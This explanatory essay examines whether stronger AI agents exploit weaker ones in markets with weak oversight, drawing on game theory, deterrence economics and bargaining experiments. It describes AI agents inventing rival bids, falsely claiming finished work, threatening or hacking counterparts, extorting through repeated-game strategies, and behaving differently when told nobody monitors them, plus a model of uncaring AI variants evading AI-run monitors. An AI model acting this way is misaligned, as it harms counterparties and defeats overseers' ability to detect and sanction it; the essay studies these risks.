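# How AI agents treat weaker agents when they compete under weak oversight

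## What counts as exploiting a weaker agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps. Companies and individuals have begun to give agents jobs that bring them into contact with other people's agents, such as buying supplies, selling goods or sharing a computer. These agents often differ in strength, and often nobody watches them closely. Researchers have recently begun to study whether stronger agents take advantage of weaker ones, and what would stop them.

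In an invented case, two online shops sell printer toner, and each is run by an agent. On a Friday evening one shop runs out with forty orders still to ship. Its customers have paid $50 a cartridge, and the shop must refund that and pay a $10 penalty for each cartridge that fails to arrive. The wholesaler charges $20 but is shut until Monday. The other shop has more toner than it can sell over the weekend. Its agent offers forty cartridges at $45 each, and the first shop's agent accepts.

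The buyer makes $5 a cartridge with the deal instead of losing $10 without it, but does $25 worse than it would have at the wholesaler's price. Most people would call the deal exploitation if the seller's agent had made up a second bidder to speed it up, but many would call it ordinary business if the agent had only named a price and waited.

### Agents, principals and ways of being weaker

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a program that repeatedly plans, acts through its tools and observes the result. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here the owner of each shop. A multi-agent system is one in which two or more agents can affect what the others do or know. The two shops form such a system, although neither owner meant to build one. Reid and colleagues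 use words such as "negotiate" and "compete" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without claiming that the program has intentions. "Deceive" and "threaten" are best read in the same way.

Deals like the toner sale are still uncommon. The industry representatives Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 mostly used their agents inside the company or gave them narrow, tightly guarded jobs with customers. But consumers' own agents had started using those customer services.

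*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into three types: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents that ought to compete cooperate instead. Seven risk factors contribute to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and weak security. The toner deal fits none of the three types very well. Under the paper's definition, an outcome counts as conflict only if some other outcome would help one party without hurting another. Moving the toner price from $45 to $25 would help the buyer only by hurting the seller, so neither price counts as conflict.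 Because a lopsided deal can still be efficient in this sense, exploitation needs its own definition.

It also needs a clear idea of weakness. An agent can be weaker than its counterpart in capability, information, resources or permissions.

Capability is the skill of the model behind the agent. In experiments on consumer sales between agents, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that users with less capable agents face significant financial losses against stronger ones. An agent can also have better information. In one simulation from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one negotiator has privileged knowledge of the other's constraints, which it can use to set its offers. Resources include money, stock, time and the outside option, which is what a party gets if it walks away. The toner buyer's outside option is a loss of $10 a cartridge.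 Huang and colleagues also had agents compete for cheap computing time where a fee could buy a guaranteed place in the queue, so some ended up with slower service or service they could not afford. Permissions are what the surrounding computer system lets an agent do. An agent with administrator rights on a shared server can halt the job of an ordinary user's agent, which cannot do the same in return.

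An agent can be weaker in one respect and stronger in another. The toner buyer might run on the best model on the market and still be in the weaker bargaining position because its shelf is empty. An advantage in one respect also doesn't reliably lead to a better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which covers bargaining in supply chains, rejects the idea that a more capable agent is simply a better bargainer, and treats capability, provider and configuration as three separate things for a principal to get right. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents correctly worked out what the other side wanted and moved their offers towards it, but typically gained nothing on their own priorities or lost ground. So an experiment that sets a large, well-informed model against a small, uninformed one may find a gap in profits, but it cannot show which difference caused the gap.

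### Hard bargaining and exploitation

Philosophers mostly use "exploitation" to mean taking unfair advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) notes that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in the opponent's defence. For agents, a workable definition is gaining from another party's weakness through deception, coercion, or terms that party would refuse if it were informed and had an alternative.

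Deception is the easiest of these to check, because a researcher can compare an agent's message with the record. For example, the seller's agent writes that somebody else has bid $44 when there is no such bid. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that claims to have completed a job it did not finish. They also describe a slower variant, in which an agent builds trust over many dealings and defects when the stakes are highest.

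Coercion means threatening to leave the other party worse off than if the two had never met. For example, a toner seller's agent might threaten to flood another shop with false complaints unless it pays. Hammond and colleagues mention hacking another party's system to limit its resources. Charging a high price for help is not coercion, because a buyer who declines is no worse off than before.

The remaining case, the $45 price, involved no lie or threat, and the buyer's agent knew everything it needed to know. It would clearly have refused if it had had an alternative, since the wholesaler charges $20. The deal therefore fails the third test, but so does nearly every price charged in a shortage, and people disagree about whether such prices are exploitative.

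The disagreement is much older than computers. In 1661, John Locke wrote that a merchant could fairly sell corn at a high price in a town near famine, because that was the going price there. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. The toner seller breaks Locke's rule by charging more than the going rate because this one buyer is stuck. The same $45 might have been fair if every shop in town had run out that weekend.

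How the parties split the gains is a poor test of exploitation, because it gives the wrong answer in the plainest cases. Here, the buyer would have paid up to $60 and the seller would have taken anything over $20, so there is $40 to share on each cartridge. The seller gets $25 of it, which is uneven but not outrageous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the gains, so by this test she is the exploiter.

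The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a benchmark close to the third test, which is the price the goods would fetch in a competitive market where neither side lacks information or acts under undue pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises objections to both conditions. Gathering information takes time and money, and people who have gathered it may fairly profit from it. Pressure can be a person's own doing. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich without having been wronged, but the case looks different if a thief took her lunch. For the toner shop, then, it matters whether its agent forgot to reorder or the rival's agent got the order cancelled. Also, if shops with stock had to sell toner at $20 to shops that had run out, agents would have little reason to keep spare toner.

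Agents also work for somebody. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for users, takes its standard from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law on acting for others. Under that standard, an agent must act loyally for its principal's benefit, stay within its authority and keep the principal's confidences. The toner agent's owner expects it to bargain hard, and if it had sold at $20 out of something like kindness, it would have given away $1,000 of the owner's money.

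An agent's loyalty to its owner is a good reason not to call every harsh price exploitation. It doesn't excuse lies or threats, because the duty to serve an owner doesn't determine what the agent may do to others. An owner may also have promised to deal fairly. Reid and colleagues point out that keeping this promise then depends on how the agent interprets it during a negotiation, and the owner may never learn that the agent broke it.

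Deception and coercion should count as exploitation in themselves. A harsh price is grounds for suspicion, but calling it exploitation should require further evidence, such as that other buyers paid less or that the seller helped cause the shortage. A study that reports only prices or profits measures bargaining power, which is the share of the gains a party can secure. Exploitation may also have occurred, but those figures alone are not enough to establish it.

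### Who pays, and who answers for it

The agent itself usually has nothing to lose. The shop owner pays the extra $1,000 for the toner, and the other owner, who receives it, has little reason to ask how it was obtained.

Accountability is the chance that somebody detects a piece of conduct, traces it to an agent or a principal, and penalizes it. The chances of each step multiply, so if each succeeds half of the time, one breach in eight is penalized. Recourse is a separate matter of whether the party that lost out can undo the deal or get its money back.

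A market of agents can lack any of these, including detection. The toner buyer sees a message about another bid, but the record that would expose the lie is on the seller's side. Reid and colleagues treat this as normal between organisations, whose logs and monitoring are not connected unless somebody builds a way to connect them.

Suppose the lie is discovered anyway. The seller's owner never told the agent to lie, and the company that trained the model has never heard of the shop. Hammond and colleagues note that if neither the user nor the developer intended a harm or should reasonably have expected it, there may be no liability for either, and that there is little case law on what they should expect. If several agents contributed to the harm, a court would also have to divide the blame.

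Sanctions are harder still, because an agent, Reid and colleagues write, "faces no real consequences" for breaking an organisation's standards of conduct. Dismissal does not deter it, and if the market keeps a record of bad behaviour, the agent may be able to return under a new name. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that punishing the principal will not be enough. Tying each agent to a human, which the paper calls "thin" identity, would solve only a small share of the problems, because agents will pursue goals in ways their principals cannot predict. The paper concludes that the law will also need "thick" identity, a way to pick out stable, coherent agents and give them incentives directly. This assumes that agents have lasting goals that a penalty can affect. For a program that starts each job with no memory of the last, fining the owner still seems likely to work better. The theory of deterrence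 addresses how large and how likely the penalty must be.

Recourse is difficult because the customers already have the toner by Monday. When a deal is between two organisations, neither can reverse it alone. People and courts take time to resolve disputes, and the agents keep trading in the meantime.

### What to compare

The $45 price alone doesn't show whether the seller exploited the buyer. One useful comparison is the same deal between equals, with the same goods, instructions and seller's model. The buyer would get a full shelf, a better model or the missing information, but only one of these at a time. Another useful comparison is the same unequal pair under stronger oversight.

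The comparison with equals shows how much worse weaker agents do, but some of that gap may come from their own mistakes, even if the stronger agent treats everyone the same way. The comparison across oversight shows whether an agent behaves better when it can be caught, but not whether weaker agents in particular benefit. Testing whether agents exploit weaker ones because nobody is watching requires making both comparisons at once.

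In a made-up example, a seller's agent under weak oversight makes false statements in 30% of deals with weaker buyers and 20% of deals with equals. Under strong oversight, the figures are 12% and 10%. The gap between weaker buyers and equals is therefore 10 percentage points under weak oversight and 2 under strong oversight, so 8 points of it depend on oversight. An agent that lied in 30% of its deals with everyone would be dishonest, but it would not be singling out weaker buyers.

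In a simulation, researchers can come fairly close to changing one condition while keeping the others fixed. Huang and colleagues repeat each condition over several trials and change only features of the interaction, such as who can talk to whom or what an action costs, while roles, prompts and objectives stay the same. Reid and colleagues describe tests that vary only what the prompt says about monitoring, for instance "no monitoring is active". Such a sentence may hint at what the experimenter wants to see, and telling a model that nobody is watching is not the same as leaving it unwatched. Stating a rule is also different from enforcing it. In the simulations of Huang and colleagues, agents sometimes kept exploiting an advantage after a warning that nothing in the environment enforced.

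No single kind of evidence covers the whole comparison. Theory can show when exploitation would benefit an agent that maximises its own returns, but not whether language models behave that way. Bargaining experiments measure quite precisely how much an agent loses by having a weaker model or missing information, but mostly in money, which raises the problem with the $45 again. Controlled conflicts are somewhat artificial, but they let agents do things that are plainly out of bounds, such as sabotage. Simulations that cover months of imagined time let grudges, reputations and debts build up, but so many things change together that it is hard to tell what caused what. Deployed systems involve real money and real victims, but they usually have no comparison group, and the public hears only about incidents that somebody detected. Tests of remedies come closest to showing that oversight matters,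 because the experimenter changes it on purpose, but an agent that stops lying under observation may have switched to something the observer does not check.

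## When exploiting a weaker party pays: the theory

The simplest theory assumes that an agent picks whatever action earns its owner the most. Under that assumption, we can work out where the incentive to exploit a weaker party is strongest and which changes should remove it.

### Detection and sanctions

Suppose a seller's agent can earn an extra $10 by inventing a rival bidder, and the marketplace fines sellers $50 for every such lie it can prove. The economist Gary Becker worked out when an offence of this kind pays. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Offenders in this model have the same motives as everybody else and differ only in their costs and benefits. For a seller that cares only about its average profit, lying pays when

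gain > probability of the sanction × size of the sanction.

If the marketplace punishes one lie in ten, the average fine is $5 a lie and the seller comes out $5 ahead. If it punishes three in ten, the average fine is $15 and the seller loses $5. The seller breaks even at two in ten.

That probability is the chance that the marketplace detects, traces and penalises a lie. If each step has a 50% chance of success, lying is still profitable. At 60% for each step, the marketplace punishes nearly 22% of lies, and lying is no longer profitable.

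A seller might also single out weaker buyers without wishing to harm them. Suppose the marketplace acts only on complaints, and a buyer's agent with a strong model and good market data catches three lies in ten, while a weaker agent catches one in ten. The same $10 lie loses money against the strong buyer but makes money against the weak one. An auditor who independently caught one lie in eight would raise the chance of catching a lie to the weak buyer to about 21%, just enough to make honesty more profitable with both.

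For a seller that cares only about its average profit, a $100 fine for one lie in ten deters as well as a $20 fine for every second lie. Since police and courts cost money, Becker noted, the cheapest policy towards such offenders would be to catch almost nobody and punish those few very harshly. Real offenders seem to respond differently, since in work Becker cites on seven felonies in the United States, the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment. Harsh fines are also harder to impose on AI agents, because a marketplace cannot collect more than somebody will actually pay. If a seller can abandon its account and open a new one for $8, the most it can lose is $8, and a lie that earns $10 is profitable even if the marketplace catches every one.

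Becker looked for the policy that minimises the combined loss from harm, enforcement and punishment. That policy normally leaves some offences unprevented, so a marketplace that tolerates a few lies is not necessarily badly run.

### Repeated dealings

Two agents that expect to meet again can do some of the enforcement themselves. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. For example, two shops might sell each other spare stock every month. If both deal honestly, each earns 3. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both cheat, each earns 1. In any single month, a shop earns more by cheating whatever the other does, but the other can cheat back in later months.

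The literature review in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* explains that repeating a game can make cooperation rational for each player without an outside enforcer, if each player's cooperation depends on the other's. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

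How much the future has to matter depends on how hard the victim can hit back. Call the payoff from cheating an honest partner T, the payoff from mutual honesty R, and the lowest payoff to which the victim can afterwards hold the cheat P′. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to next month's earnings relative to this month's. It is 0.8 if there is an 80% chance of another deal and the player doesn't otherwise mind waiting. Honesty for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating now and facing retaliation ever after is worth T + δP′/(1 − δ). Honesty does at least as well when

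δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P′).

With T = 5 and R = 3, the requirement rises quickly as the victim gets weaker.

| Payoff to which the victim can hold the cheat (P′) | Discount factor needed | Average number of deals this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 3 or more | no value below 1 is enough | no finite number |

An equal partner can retaliate by reducing the cheat's payoff to 1. A weaker partner often cannot, perhaps because the cheat has other suppliers that are almost as good, or because the weaker shop needs the stock too badly to stop buying. Once P′ reaches 3, retaliation no longer harms the cheat, and the weaker partner cannot enforce cooperation alone, however long the relationship lasts.

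Other traders can punish a strong party when its victim is too weak to retaliate. Suppose a strong seller meets a new buyer every month. After its first breach, some share of later buyers has heard about it and gives the seller only 1, while the seller cheats the rest for 5 each. If 80% have heard, the seller averages 1.8 a month, and substituting 1.8 for P′ gives a required discount factor of 0.625. If only half have heard, it averages 3, the same as it would have earned by staying honest, so it keeps the gain from the first breach and loses nothing later. With these payoffs, reputation can deter cheating only if more than half of later buyers hear about the breach.

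A fine can deter cheating even if news of the breach doesn't spread. When the victim's retaliation has no effect, each breach is worth 2 to the cheat, so a third party has to impose an average fine of at least 2 per breach, for instance by fining one breach in ten 20. This is Becker's condition again, except that the marketplace or a court imposes the penalty that an equal partner would have imposed without help.

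### Bargaining and alternatives

A stronger agent may not need to break a rule or a promise, because it can hold out for a better price. Suppose a buyer values something at 30 and the seller can supply it for 10, so there is 20 to share. In John Nash's bargaining solution, the price maximises the product of the two parties' gains compared with having no deal. If they have equal power, that price is 20. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a version that weights each party's gain by its bargaining power, which represents advantages such as patience and speed. If the seller has enough power to get 70% of the gains, the price is 24.

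Suppose the buyer now finds another supplier who charges 18. Buying there would leave the buyer 12 better off, so only 8 of the original 20 depends on a deal with the first seller. That seller still takes 70% of the 8, or 5.6, and the price falls to 15.6. In other bargaining models, the alternative only caps the price, which would fall to 18. In both cases, the second supplier helps the buyer more than equal bargaining power would have. This is one reason to consider market rules that create alternatives, as well as better agents for weaker parties.

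A stronger party can also make refusal worse for the weaker one. Suppose the seller can credibly threaten to inflict 10 of damage on a buyer who refuses, at no cost to itself. Refusing now leaves the buyer at −10 instead of 0, so the parties bargain over 30 rather than 20. The seller's 70% share is 21, and the price is 31. The buyer accepts because paying 31 for something worth 30 loses 1, while refusing loses 10. Both sides prefer the deal to no deal, but the buyer is worse off than if it had never met the seller.

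The threat works only if the buyer believes it, and a seller often gains nothing by carrying out a threat that has already failed. An agent that could visibly commit in advance to carrying out its threat would not have this problem. Hammond and colleagues list limits on this power to commit as a research direction, although it would also help honest agents make credible promises.

### Extortion without a threat

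A player in a repeated game can sometimes take an unfair share without an explicit threat and without any advantage in the rules. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of strategies that fix the relation between the two players' scores whatever the other player does. An extortionate strategy makes the extortioner's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff a fixed multiple of the victim's:

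extortioner's score − 1 = χ × (victim's score − 1).

The multiple χ is the extortion factor. At χ = 1 the terms are fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce them.

With a factor of 3 and the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the two shops, the extortioner bases each move only on the previous round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it cooperated and its partner defected, 7/26 after it defected and its partner cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. Against a victim who always cooperates, the extortioner in the long run cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73 a round, while the victim averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11, or about 1.91.

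The victim can't improve on this by defecting. If it always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating for good and both get 1. Anything the victim does to raise its own surplus raises the extortioner's by three times as much. The extortioner can demand only so much, because the victim needs some reason to cooperate. At a factor of 5, the scores are 3.94 and 1.59. As the factor grows without bound, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33 but the victim's falls toward 1, which it could get by defecting.

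Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory would not help the victim. Skill at maximising its own score would not help either, because the strategy that does so is to give in. It would help the victim to recognise that the extortioner may change its strategy under pressure. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", refusing to give in hurts the victim without changing what the extortioner does.

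Critics soon pointed out that extortioners do badly against each other. Two of them hold each other to a payoff of 1, so extortion works less well as it spreads. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated populations in which players copy successful strategies, and found that evolution favoured extortion only in very small ones. Extortion also succeeded in a game between two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, where extortioners never play each other. When one side adapted more slowly than the other, it ended up with over 90% of the surplus on average. A market in which one company's selling agents deal with everybody else's buying agents would have a similar structure. According to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), extortion can also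 succeed when players recognise each other and exploit only outsiders. Copies of one AI model might be able to do this.

Opponents can also refuse to be extorted. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) describes "unbending" strategies, which make extortion backfire and can steer an adapting extortioner towards fair terms. In the mathematical model of *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), players interact with their neighbours on a grid. Extortioners with a large enough extortion factor come to make up half of a population whose other members always cooperate, but when unbending players are present, extortioners cannot dominate however large their factor is.

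People are fairly resistant to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what their opponent was. Extortionate programs outscored the students they faced, but generous programs, which let the student come out ahead, earned over 18% more than extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortioners and 67.7% with generous programs. Against the strongest extortioner, cooperating 10% less cost a student about 1 cent a round and cost the program about 3, so the students were in effect paying to punish it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found instead that extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. An earlier version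 of their paper, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), suggests that the students in the 2014 experiment may have had too little opportunity to learn that cooperating paid.

All of those students had as much power as their opponents. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave one randomly chosen member of each group the right to replace a partner every ten rounds. Slightly fewer than half of the players with this power became extortioners (13 of 29), compared with 1 of 17 players in the same position without it. This is good evidence that one-sided power causes extortion. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1, while in groups whose powerful member did not extort, both sides earned 22.1. These figures are weaker evidence of how extortion affects earnings, because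 the players chose whether to extort, and groups with an extortioner may have differed in other ways.

Whether extortion pays also depends on incentives. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less from the game than generous ones, and earned more overall only because of a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partners. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort but succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In the other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. Researchers have since trained language-model agents to shape their opponents' behaviour, so it matters whether an opposing agent responds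 like a simple learner or like the human players in these experiments.

### When the stronger party no longer needs the weaker one

An extortioner still needs its victim to cooperate. Mohseni considers what happens when a stronger party needs nothing. The weaker party in this model is humanity and the stronger one is the whole population of AI systems, so the results do not carry over directly to two agents in a market. The target is the hope that people and AI will go on needing each other, which would keep the relationship good for both. The argument has four premises:

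1. A mutually beneficial relationship lasts only while people are better off than they were before AI.
2. People are better off only if they have enough leverage over AI, or if AI cares enough about them.
3. As AI becomes more capable, people lose their leverage.
4. AI goes on caring enough only while something reliably sanctions the AI variants that do not.

Mohseni concludes that, as AI becomes more capable, the relationship stays mutually beneficial only under reliable sanctions.

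The premise about being better off is a definition, and it is easy to satisfy. The $45 toner sale would satisfy it, because the sale left the buyer better off than no deal. A relationship can therefore be mutually beneficial in Mohseni's sense and still be exploitative. Mohseni accepts that a standard of fair division would judge some outcomes differently.

The premise about leverage follows from the model, in which people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Human leverage is the output AI would lose without people plus the damage people could do if bargaining failed, both as fractions of AI's output. An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them as well off as before only if their leverage exceeds the share of resources they need to stay that well off. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, that share is a quarter in Mohseni's formula. If AI would lose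 40% of its output without people, a deal that suits both sides is possible (ignoring any minimum cost of keeping human labour and institutions going). If it would lose only 10%, people must also be able to threaten damage worth more than 15% of its output. Even then, an AI with enough bargaining power could settle on terms that leave people worse off than before.

The AI's capability cancels out of the dependence part of this condition, because greater capability raises the gains from working with people and from working alone by the same proportion. An extremely capable AI that could not function without people would still have a reason to work with them.

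So the argument depends heavily on the premise that people lose their leverage, which Mohseni assumes rather than proves. AI that could do all human work, with robots to build its chips, would no longer depend on people, and there are precedents. The United States, for example, lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. But new tasks for people may keep appearing. Mohseni answers a related argument, that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, by pointing out that their contribution has to be worth more than the resources they need. It must also be hard to replace. If several groups of people can supply the same input, they bid each other down until each gets only what it would have had with no deal. The premise looks plausible in the long run, but the model doesn't show when AI would stop needing people, and for now it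 depends on them for chips, power and maintenance.

Losing leverage would not by itself make people worse off, since an AI that needs nothing from them might leave them alone. Mohseni grants this but argues that an AI with open-ended goals would still compete with people for land and energy. The claim that AI would eventually need to be almost perfectly aligned with people also assumes such goals. If the productivity of resources in human hands grew as fast as AI's capability, less alignment could be enough.

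The premise about sanctions has nearly the same form as Becker's condition. Suppose AI variants that care about people leave them 20% of resources, and variants that don't care leave them nothing. If monitors detect half of the uncaring variants and take 30% of their resources, the average penalty is 15%, which is less than the 20% that caring variants give up, so uncaring variants spread. If monitors detect 80%, the average penalty is 24%, and uncaring variants die out. But if the monitors come from the AI population, detection gets worse as uncaring variants become more common. In this example, uncaring variants take over once they make up more than about one in six of the population.

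This result assumes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. At present, developers decide which models to copy and customers decide which to buy, so a model that hoarded resources would not automatically multiply. Mohseni counts both choices as sanctions, which makes the premise easier to accept but less informative, because almost any outside pressure towards good behaviour then qualifies as a sanction.

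### Predictions for experiments

A language model learns from human writing and training that rewards helpfulness, so it might refuse a profitable lie or tell an unprofitable one. Experiments can change one quantity at a time and compare the model's behaviour with the calculations above.

1. With a gain of 10 and a sanction of 50, agents that know the odds should mostly stop lying once the chance of a sanction passes 20%. If a warning with no sanction attached works just as well, they are responding to the wording and not to the cost.
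2. An outside auditor should narrow the gap between how agents treat weak and equal partners. Leaving each buyer to catch lies for itself should widen it.
3. Cheating should rise in a deal that both agents know to be their last, where the discount factor is effectively zero. Partners who are easy to replace should see it earlier.
4. An alternative offer at 18 should bring a price of 24 down to 18 or less, even if the seller has a much better model. If the price stays at 24, the buyer's agent is failing to use its alternative, which is a problem of capability and not of bargaining position.
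5. Giving one agent the sole right to replace its partners should produce more extortion, as it did among the students, and giving both sides that right should produce less.
6. Agents that earn a reward for beating their partner should extort more than agents that earn a reward for total profit, even where extortion lowers their own profit.

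## Bargaining between strong and weak models

*Project Deal* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, describes a week-long trial in December 2025 in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of the company's employees. Most bargaining experiments use imaginary goods, but these employees met afterwards and handed over what their agents had sold, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

### A market in employees' belongings

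Claude interviewed each of the 69 participating employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, the company's chat system, with no human approving deals or stepping in. In the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

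Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, only one of which decided who got what. In that market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know how the markets differed or which one would decide who got what.

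Anthropic assigned the models at random, so Opus users are unlikely to have done better just because they had better things to sell. Anthropic also used person fixed effects, which in effect compare each participant's results under Opus with their own results under Haiku. Someone selling a desirable snowboard has it in both markets, so the snowboard can't explain the difference.

Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Anthropic also compared prices for sales of the same item across all 782 deals from the four markets. Opus got $2.68 more for an item than Haiku when selling it and paid $2.45 less when buying it. These are large differences in a market with a median price of $12. In one case, a seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

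The two extra deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users, since once an Opus agent buys the only bike, no other agent can. The market that counted had only Opus agents and produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199, so there is no sign that better models created more trade overall. The price estimates are limited because only completed deals have a price. Anthropic notes that the estimates may overstate how well Opus agents haggled if those agents were better at finding promising deals.

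Participants mostly seem not to have noticed which model they had. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the results of their Opus market higher and 11 ranked those of their Haiku market higher. If people with weak agents don't know they are losing money, a marketplace that acts only on complaints will not help them.

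But with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a real but moderate preference could easily have gone undetected. People were also ranking everything they had bought and sold, and they may care more about getting the right board game than about paying $2 less for it.

Asking for an aggressive agent made little difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and Anthropic found no significant effect on price after adjusting for this. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who asked for aggressive agents did not pay significantly less. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between models because participants chose their own instructions, whereas models were assigned at random.

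### What a price gap leaves open

When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The two averages cover different goods, so the $5.55 gap is not direct evidence that strong agents overcharge weak ones. Because most items in this market were cheap, a few bikes in one group could change its average by several dollars. For identical items, a Haiku buyer paid $2.45 more than an Opus buyer, less than half of the gap between the averages.

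Anthropic's analysis can't show whether Opus sellers took extra advantage of Haiku buyers, because it estimates one average effect for buyers and one for sellers. Haiku buyers paid an average of $2.45 more than Opus buyers. If they paid that much more whichever model was selling, they were just poor bargainers. If they instead paid, say, $1 more when Haiku was selling and $4 more when Opus was selling, the Opus sellers were getting something extra out of the buyers' weakness.

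Even the second pattern would not establish exploitation. Buyers could keep their money or look at other listings, and Anthropic does not report that Opus got its better prices by lying or making threats. The participants were colleagues, and at least one asked for a nice agent that would not haggle. Oversight was the same in all four markets, so the trial gives no evidence about the effect of oversight.

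### Weak sellers and weak buyers

*The Automated but Risky Game* controls the goods more tightly. Its agents haggle over real products, from electronics to houses, in simulated sales. Both sides know the list price, only the seller knows the wholesale cost (which GPT-4o estimated), and the buyer has a budget. The strong model is DeepSeek-R1, and the weak ones are GPT-3.5 and two small versions of Qwen2.5. The baseline is DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with a copy of itself.

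| Seller | Buyer | Average discount from the list price |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 11.3% |

Weak buyers gave up at most about 3 points of discount, while weak sellers conceded 5 to 11 points more than DeepSeek-R1 did. As a result, weak buyers paid 1–2% more and weak sellers took in 7–14% less. The products include houses, so the average payment in every pairing was over $1.2 million, and these payment percentages mainly reflect the most expensive properties. They also understate how much profit weak sellers lost. A seller that buys something for $80 and sells it for $86 instead of $100 takes in 14% less but makes 70% less profit.

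The list price probably explains part of this imbalance. A buyer that accepts it loses only the 6% discount that a better bargainer would have won. A seller can be talked down much further, towards its cost and sometimes below it. GPT-3.5 sold below cost about 6% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 0.5% of the time.

Some buyers paid more than the list price, mostly when their budget was 20% above it. In the conversations the researchers read, the seller often asked early how much the buyer could spend. Many buyers told the seller their budget, despite an instruction not to reveal it unless necessary, and the seller then quoted a price close to it. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the DeepSeek models did not overpay in this way.

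This sale above the list price comes closer to exploitation than a gap in average prices does. The buyer's owner would surely have refused it, and other buyers got the same product for less. But the buyer's agent knew the list price and could have walked away, so much of the blame lies with its own mistake. A marketplace could prevent this loss by rejecting any offer above the list price.

Weak sellers also did worse than weak buyers in a test of newer models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer and a seller have to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. GPT-5.2 bargained against the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles, and each model also bargained against itself for comparison, with 240 negotiations for each combination. The table gives the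 buyer's average share of the gains.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

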